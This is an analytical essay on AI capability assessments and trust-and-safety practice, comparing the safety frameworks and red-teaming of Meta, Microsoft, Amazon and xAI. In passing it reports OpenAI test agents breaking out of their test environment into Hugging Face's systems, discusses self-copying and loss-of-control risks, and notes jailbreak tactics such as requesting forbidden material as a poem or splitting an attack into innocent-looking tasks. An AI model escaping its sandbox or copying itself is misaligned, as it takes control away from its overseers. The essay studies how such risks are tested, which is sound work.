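A low threshold for reporting users to the police also has drawbacks. Most people who write about violence never commit any, and a company that reported them all would expose many innocent users and overwhelm the police. This helps explain why, in the summer of 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk without waiting for an attack but wanted signs of an imminent plan before it reported a user. A false alarm about a model leads to extra safeguards and some unnecessary refusals, while a false alarm about a person can send armed police to an innocent person's home. That is a good reason for different thresholds, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's threshold for reporting users was right.

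### What investigators and testers need from each other

In all of these cases, somebody could ban the user. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's own test agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so there was no outside user to report or ban. Experts quoted in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models* (Nolan, 2026) thought the models might have reached a risk level at which OpenAI's policy required it to pause their development.

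Where there are users to monitor, investigators can correct testers' assumptions about those users. Anthropic's testers could now imitate the espionage group by splitting an attack into innocent-looking tasks, giving the model a false cover story and running many copies at once. They could also measure how much time people lose checking invented results. In its February 2026 cases, OpenAI noticed that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, mainly because some accounts posting them were more popular. Testing how persuasively a model writes would not have revealed this.

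Testers can in turn show investigators what to look for. Reviewers who see only a forbidden question about a virus can't easily tell whether the answer was dangerous, but a specialist who has studied where novices fail may recognise the one detail that matters. Tests can also show when investigators' conclusions are out of date. OpenAI's finding that hackers had gained no new abilities applied only to the models they had used, so a sharp rise in a new model's test scores would be a reason to investigate again.

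Investigators need to give testers the whole exchange, the version of the model, the safeguards that were running, and what the user tried after a refusal, not just the number of accounts they banned. Testers need to tell investigators which kinds of help would matter most to an attacker, which wordings got past the safeguards, and whether a model's risk rating has changed. Privacy limits what investigators can share, but a tester can often work from a reconstructed request without knowing who sent the original.

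OpenAI says its safety teams use its investigations to improve threat models, detection, policies and model behaviour. Anthropic used the espionage case to improve its classifiers, start work on earlier detection and inform its policies on cyber harm. Neither company reports changing a capability rating because of one of these cases, although OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework provided for that. One remedy would be to require anyone who lowers a rating to explain in writing why recent exchanges like those about biological weapons don't count against the decision.

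Malicious users often work with several models, so each company's investigators may see only part of what they are doing. Companies therefore have to share some of their information. In 2025, for example, Anthropic published an account of a propaganda operation it had stopped, and OpenAI was able to link the operation to a group whose accounts OpenAI had closed the year before.

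## Would trust and safety have produced capability assessments by itself?

People who feared a catastrophe helped start capability testing at the labs. To judge how much the testing depended on them, suppose the same models had come out on the same dates, but nobody at the labs had worried about catastrophic risk.

The supposition is artificial. Some of the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic did worry about it, and without them the models might have come later or from other companies. But if the models stay the same, we can concentrate on who would have tested them, and for what. There are four possible outcomes:

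- Trust and safety teams would have run the same assessments at the same time. Somebody would have tested GPT-4 for weapons knowledge, and for the ability to copy itself, before its release in March 2023.
- They would have run the same assessments later, for example after an attack or a new law.
- They would have run weaker assessments, without a baseline, serious elicitation or a threshold that obliged the company to act.
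- They would have run none, and relied on refusals, monitoring and bans.

An assessment can be both late and weak, and the outcome need not be the same for every danger.

### What Meta tested before Llama 2

Meta is the most useful comparison because it had a very large trust and safety operation long before it released a chatbot. In July 2023 it released Llama 2, a language model that anyone could download. The accompanying paper, *Llama 2* (2023), describes a red team of more than 350 employees, contract workers and outside vendors.

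The paper lists experts in cybersecurity, election fraud, misinformation on social media, law, policy, civil rights, ethics, software engineering, machine learning, responsible AI and creative writing. The list includes no biologists, chemists or terrorism specialists, though it may be incomplete. A platform preparing for an election might have assembled a similar group. Even at Meta, the work may not have belonged to the trust and safety department, since the company's head of Responsible AI presented it (Canton, 2023, *Responsible AI in the age of GenAI*).

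Each tester received definitions of the risk categories and a few examples, then joined a small team that focused on one category or one way of attacking the model. The categories included human trafficking, controlled substances, sexually explicit material and unqualified medical advice. Testers wrote conversations and rated how risky each one was. They found, for instance, that early versions would usually produce forbidden material when asked for it as a song or poem.

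Meta measured progress by how many times per hour each expert got a rule-breaking answer from the model. For one of the smaller models, the number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. This is a sensible measure of how well a model refuses, but it doesn't show whether any of the answers would have helped a criminal.

Meta also tested whether its models could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It reported the results in half a sentence, saying the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". It did not describe the questions or give a baseline.

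The word "mitigated" offers little reassurance about a model that people can download. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who teaches a course on trust and safety at Stanford, explains in *AI Safety Part I* (2026) that free tools can, within minutes, remove such a model's ability to refuse. So the reassurance depends entirely on the finding that the help was marginal, which readers could not check.

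Even so, Meta, a company with a strong platform tradition, tested its model for weapons risks before release. Its researchers wrote that it was "insufficient to identify risks solely via ex post facto usage and analysis", but also that they were testing proactively "as has been done for other LLMs" (large language models). OpenAI had published its account of the weapons tests on GPT-4 four months earlier. Meta's tests therefore show that a platform company would test for these risks once it had an example to follow, but not whether it would have had the idea by itself.

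### Banned content, incidents and terrorism specialists

Without that example, a trust and safety team could have started from its list of banned content. A policy team writing chatbot rules would probably have started from its platform's existing rules, including any against instructions for making weapons. The usual pre-launch review would then have triggered policy testing, which has no baseline and can't show what a model could do if it didn't refuse.

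The team might have gone further once a model answered a question about nerve agents, because a reviewer would have needed a chemist to judge how serious the answer was. Experts did judge ChatGPT's answers about poisons in this way, after users had received them. Trust and safety work can therefore lead to expert assessment, but only of answers to questions the model did not refuse.

A public incident would have been a more powerful trigger. If the police had found a chatbot's instructions on an attacker's computer, other developers would probably have checked within days whether their own models gave the same help. Those checks would have stayed close to the case. After xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in 2025, a researcher quoted by The Verge Today criticised the company's response as patchwork: "You cannot just adjust the system prompt for everything that happens." (The system prompt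 is the set of standing instructions that a company gives its model.)

The first incident involving a biological weapon could be catastrophic. People might learn the same lesson from a failed plot that did little harm, but nobody can ensure that a failed plot happens first.

Terrorism specialists could have started assessing models without waiting for an incident, since some of them already work in trust and safety. At least one extremism expert at the workshops in Google offices had tried to get weapons information out of chatbots, which takes only curiosity and access to a model. These specialists would probably have tested for what terrorist groups are known to want, such as propaganda, help with recruiting, and bombs. Few would have known which laboratory steps novices fail at. Unless the company gave them access before launch, they would have tested the public version, with its safeguards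 on.

### What a security team would have tested

Security red teaming is closer to capability assessment than any other practice technology companies already had. Security testers look for flaws before anyone has exploited them, and a serious flaw matters even if no attacker has ever used it.

Microsoft (2023) reports that it set up a red team for AI systems in 2018, and gives prompt injection, harmful content and leaks of personal information as examples of what the team might look for in a language model. In each case, the system fails its owner or its users. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips, describes a rough division in the industry between cybersecurity red teaming, which examines the software around a model, and content red teaming, which examines what the model writes. Measuring how much a model helps a novice make a weapon doesn't fit easily into either. Microsoft did plan to have outsiders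 test its most capable new models for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, but it linked this plan to commitments it made at the White House in July 2023.

Red teaming of language models was also very new. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) draws on interviews with 28 people who tried to make language models misbehave. Interest in these models had risen sharply in late 2022, and the paper reports that formal red teams for them "barely existed" at the time of the study. When OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, security departments had no standard procedure to give it.

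Security teams would very probably have tested whether models could hack, because defending against hackers is their job. They would have started when a model could write good code. Meta ran such tests on Llama 3 in July 2024, before it had published a framework. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that two versions of the model could identify the services and open ports on a network but failed to break into a vulnerable machine in 20 and 23 attempts.

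Meta also measured uplift by having people attempt a hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with the internet and Llama 3. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in skill between two groups, but the participants had already practised once when they got the model, which could make it look more helpful than it was.

Meta also ran uplift tests for chemical and biological weapons, a large advance on the half-sentence of the year before. The technical lead for red teaming Llama 3, Ivan Evtimov, worked in a group called Gen AI Trust & Safety, according to *Taming the Beast*, a conference talk by Pavlova and Evtimov. This is the best evidence that the work can belong to trust and safety. It is not conclusive, because Evtimov had done research on cybersecurity and it isn't clear whether his group designed the weapons tests. Meta also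 had several examples to learn from by 2024.

A security tradition would have lacked biologists and a reason to consider harm without an attacker. Its threat models normally include someone who wants to break in, and there is no such person when a model copies itself to a new server.

### When governments ask

Governments had their own reasons to ask for tests. Officials who deal with biological or nuclear weapons may want to know whether a chatbot helps people build them, even if they don't believe in superhuman AI. They also have knowledge that companies lack. In the current version of its framework, Meta acknowledges that assessing some catastrophic risks "will necessarily include working with government officials".

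In September 2023 the British technology secretary asked leading AI companies for their safety policies, and they published them on 27 October. The same day, the government released a paper on good practice, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which recommended that companies set risk thresholds in advance and be ready to pause if they lacked the safeguards for them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to do something similar. According to CIO Dive, they aimed to publish their thresholds by a summit in France in early 2025.

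This route would have produced tests for the dangers that worry officials, mainly weapons and cyberattacks. But officials had not worked out the method alone. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* notes that several companies were already using the approach it recommended. METR, which began as the group that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, had introduced the idea of such safety policies earlier in 2023. Governments were partly asking the industry to adopt a method that a few worried people had already designed.

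If nobody at the labs had done that, officials might have asked for something vaguer, such as the yearly risk assessments that European law requires of large platforms. Or they might have got the design from worried people in universities, charities and government advisory jobs, who would still have been there even if the labs had employed no such people.

Demanding safety measures also does not guarantee that companies will adopt them. By December 2025, twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments, but METR counted only twelve published policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Mistral, the leading European developer, last on safety, although the EU regulates AI more strictly than most governments do. The institute campaigns on extreme risks from AI, and its grades reflect its reviewers' priorities.

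### Four companies that published later

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI eventually published their own frameworks. All four have some connection to platform trust and safety, including Amazon, which runs a huge marketplace, and xAI, whose chatbot is built into the social network X.

| Company | First framework | Dangers it covered | Known outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Seoul commitments |
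| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft) | Malicious use, including weapons; loss of control | Later versions refer to Californian and EU rules |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced autonomy | Seoul commitments |
| Amazon | By March 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | Seoul commitments |

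The policies' dates fit the deadline in France far better than they fit any event in the companies' moderation work. METR compared three policies in August 2024 and twelve in its next comparison (METR, 2025). Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) traces its "genesis" to Seoul. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) likewise points out that Meta did not publish entirely at its own discretion.

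The companies could also copy one another. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members' frameworks typically have the same two stages: testing whether a model has crossed a threshold and, if it has, adding safeguards and checking them.

Meta (2025) covers a risk only if it is plausible, catastrophic, "net new" (impossible with existing tools) and either instantaneous or irremediable. Two months later, OpenAI revised its framework and adopted five criteria, four of which closely match Meta's. OpenAI may have borrowed them, or both companies may have taken them from shared discussions. Either way, Meta, the company with the platform tradition, published first, so ideas did not pass only from the early labs to the latecomers.

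This confounds the comparison. If a company published its framework after a public example and a promise to governments, the framework isn't evidence of what the company would have done without them. The parts the company left out or weakened are more informative, because it made those choices despite the example and the pressure.

Meta left out loss of control, the danger that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it. A model also reached Meta's highest risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack, so one that gave an attacker substantial help might not qualify if another available model gave the same help. A critic argued in an Effective Altruism Forum post, also called *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, that Meta could easily avoid ever having to stop development, for example by narrowing the use it proposed for the model.

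In April 2026 Meta announced a stricter version in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers loss of control and whether a model would "substantially contribute" to an attack. Assessors typically test the model before it has safeguards, and two named officials are responsible for deciding whether to release it. A weak assessment can thus become a fuller one in little more than a year, but Meta had gained new staff in the meantime. The first report under the new rules, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), came from teams for preparedness, red teaming, alignment and AI security. "Preparedness" was OpenAI's name for this work. At least one veteran took part, as PulseAugur's *Meta releases Muse Spark LLM after safety and risk assessment* lists Evtimov among the authors.

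At xAI the pattern was almost the reverse. Its founder, Elon Musk, has warned for years that AI could threaten humanity, and the company's first draft included loss of control (xAI (2025)). But the draft applied only to models not yet in development. xAI promised an update within three months but took six (xAI (2025)), and in between it released Grok 4 without a safety report (Fortune (2025)). xAI says the December 2025 version complies with a new Californian law (xAI (2025)), and xAI (2026) follows the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. In the Future of Life Institute's ranking, xAI fell from fourth to seventh with a failing grade, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. A leader's worry about catastrophe evidently affects which dangers a company lists, but it isn't enough to get the tests done.

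Microsoft offers the most interesting evidence of early foresight. In 2021 it set up a Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI to review advanced models before release, "well ahead of regulation or external commitments". The two companies agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review, which included assessing what the model could do. The board later examined GPT-4. This case does not cleanly test whether trust and safety would have produced capability assessments by itself, because OpenAI already employed people who worried about catastrophe.

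Microsoft's framework tests models in two stages, which suits a company with many products. Microsoft first gives its most advanced models inexpensive tests of general abilities such as reasoning, planning and software engineering, and repeats these at least every six months. Only models that show a significant jump go on to a deeper assessment with full elicitation. A large trust and safety department could run the first tests itself and call in specialists, such as virologists, only when a model did unusually well.

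### Which outcome is most likely?

Security teams would probably have developed similar tests for hacking, and not much later. They had the skills and a professional interest, and they had an obvious reason to begin once models could program well. They might not have set thresholds that could stop a release, because a security review usually ends with a list of things to fix.

Trust and safety alone seems most likely to have produced later and weaker tests for chemical and biological weapons. There would probably have been some tests, because the subject would have been on the list of banned content from the start. But such a list leads to tests of whether a model refuses. Llama 2 is the best available example of a platform company's early work. Hundreds of people tested whether it followed the rules, but the weapons tests took up only half a sentence of its paper. Stronger tests would probably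 have come only after governments acted or a model gave an alarming answer.

Tests for self-copying and other forms of loss of control might not have appeared for years. None of the five routes leads to such tests without an incident, and Meta did not include the danger until 2026. An incident like the breakout of OpenAI's test agents in July 2026 would have prompted them. But that breakout happened during a test of hacking ability, so a company that ran no hacking tests would have had to wait for a different incident.

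Developers found little immediate danger before 2025, so a company that only began assessing capabilities early that year would have missed few dangerous models, but it would have lacked practice. Anthropic had taken about two years to progress from expert judgement to more systematic measurement, so a company starting in 2025 would have had to test the first worrying models with 2023 methods. Weak tests could do more damage than late ones, because a company that has run a poor test may believe it has checked its model adequately.

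### Culture or circumstances?

Critics who think trust and safety teams would have been late to assess capabilities blame a culture that reacts to harm, and there is some support for this. Stamos, a prominent teacher of the subject, summarizes the field's key question as "How is AI being misused?" and its timeline as immediate. But his slides for the same lecture also put frameworks for weapons and hacking in the trust and safety column and cover uplift tests. By 2026, at least, he saw no conflict between the field and this kind of testing.

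The other explanations concern what the teams were able to do. Alice, a company that sells safety services, describes several customers' experiences. At one multinational, a trust and safety leader set aside money for work on generative AI in early 2023, then lost much of her staff and budget and learned that a new Responsible AI department had taken over the task. At a second company, a manager of investigators and moderators had to advise on model safety. His team didn't understand the basic concepts, bought services it couldn't assess and kept the suppliers away from the company's AI specialists. It eventually lost the project. A senior executive at a third company did not know which department was responsible for AI safety, because companies keep new models secret to protect their share price.

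These anonymous anecdotes come from Alice, a company that wants trust and safety teams to keep their budgets. But the story about the manager is more believable because it is unflattering to Alice's customers. The stories illustrate shortages of staff, expertise and access, all of which can occur without a reactive culture.

Early access to a model does not seem to be enough to make a trust and safety team assess its dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's team had GPT-4 seven months before its release and soon tried using it to moderate content. That fits the cultural explanation, though the team was small and other people were responsible for testing the model for weapons-related capabilities.

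The importance of authority is harder to judge. At Microsoft, senior executives or their delegates decide whether to release a model, and at Meta the two officials do. Neither company's framework gives the head of trust and safety that power. The researchers who design capability tests generally lack it too, but that didn't prevent them from designing the tests.

Commercial incentives may be at least as important as any of these. A chatbot that insults customers embarrasses its maker immediately, while a model that could help with a weapon may cause no trouble for years. Testing can also delay a launch. A company under this pressure would spend on moderation and neglect capability tests, whatever its moderators believed. But Anthropic argued that thresholds let it develop models with more confidence, and some customers may prefer a supplier that tests its models thoroughly.

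These explanations lead to different expectations, which outsiders could check if companies released more of their records.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see if it were correct |
|---|---|
| Reactive culture | A team with enough people, early access, scientists and a say over release still tests only for familiar abuses |
| Too few staff | Teams start capability tests when they grow and drop them after layoffs |
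| No authority over release | Records show staff proposing tests and managers turning them down |
| No early access | Teams that get a model months before launch test what it can do, while others check only its refusals |
| Commercial incentives | Tests appear when customers or regulators want them and shrink when they would delay a launch, whoever leads the team |
| Missing expertise | A team begins testing soon after a biologist or machine learning researcher joins |

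Several of these could be true at once, so the most useful cases are those where only one thing changes. For example, a company might give an existing trust and safety team access to models three months earlier without changing its budget or leadership.

Documents from before March 2023 would be especially valuable, because OpenAI had not yet published the tests on GPT-4 for others to copy. Google and Meta were already developing language models. The argument that trust and safety had a reactive culture would be much weaker if their reviewers were already asking whether a model could help someone make a weapon. It would be stronger if the reviewers had the time and access to look into this question but nobody raised it.

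New evidence is harder to get now that every large developer knows what a capability assessment is. Alice reports that one leading technology platform is forming a team within its trust and safety department to coordinate red teaming of all its generative AI. If that team tests for biological weapons risks, it may only be following the industry. Testing for a danger that no company or government had yet listed would be more revealing.
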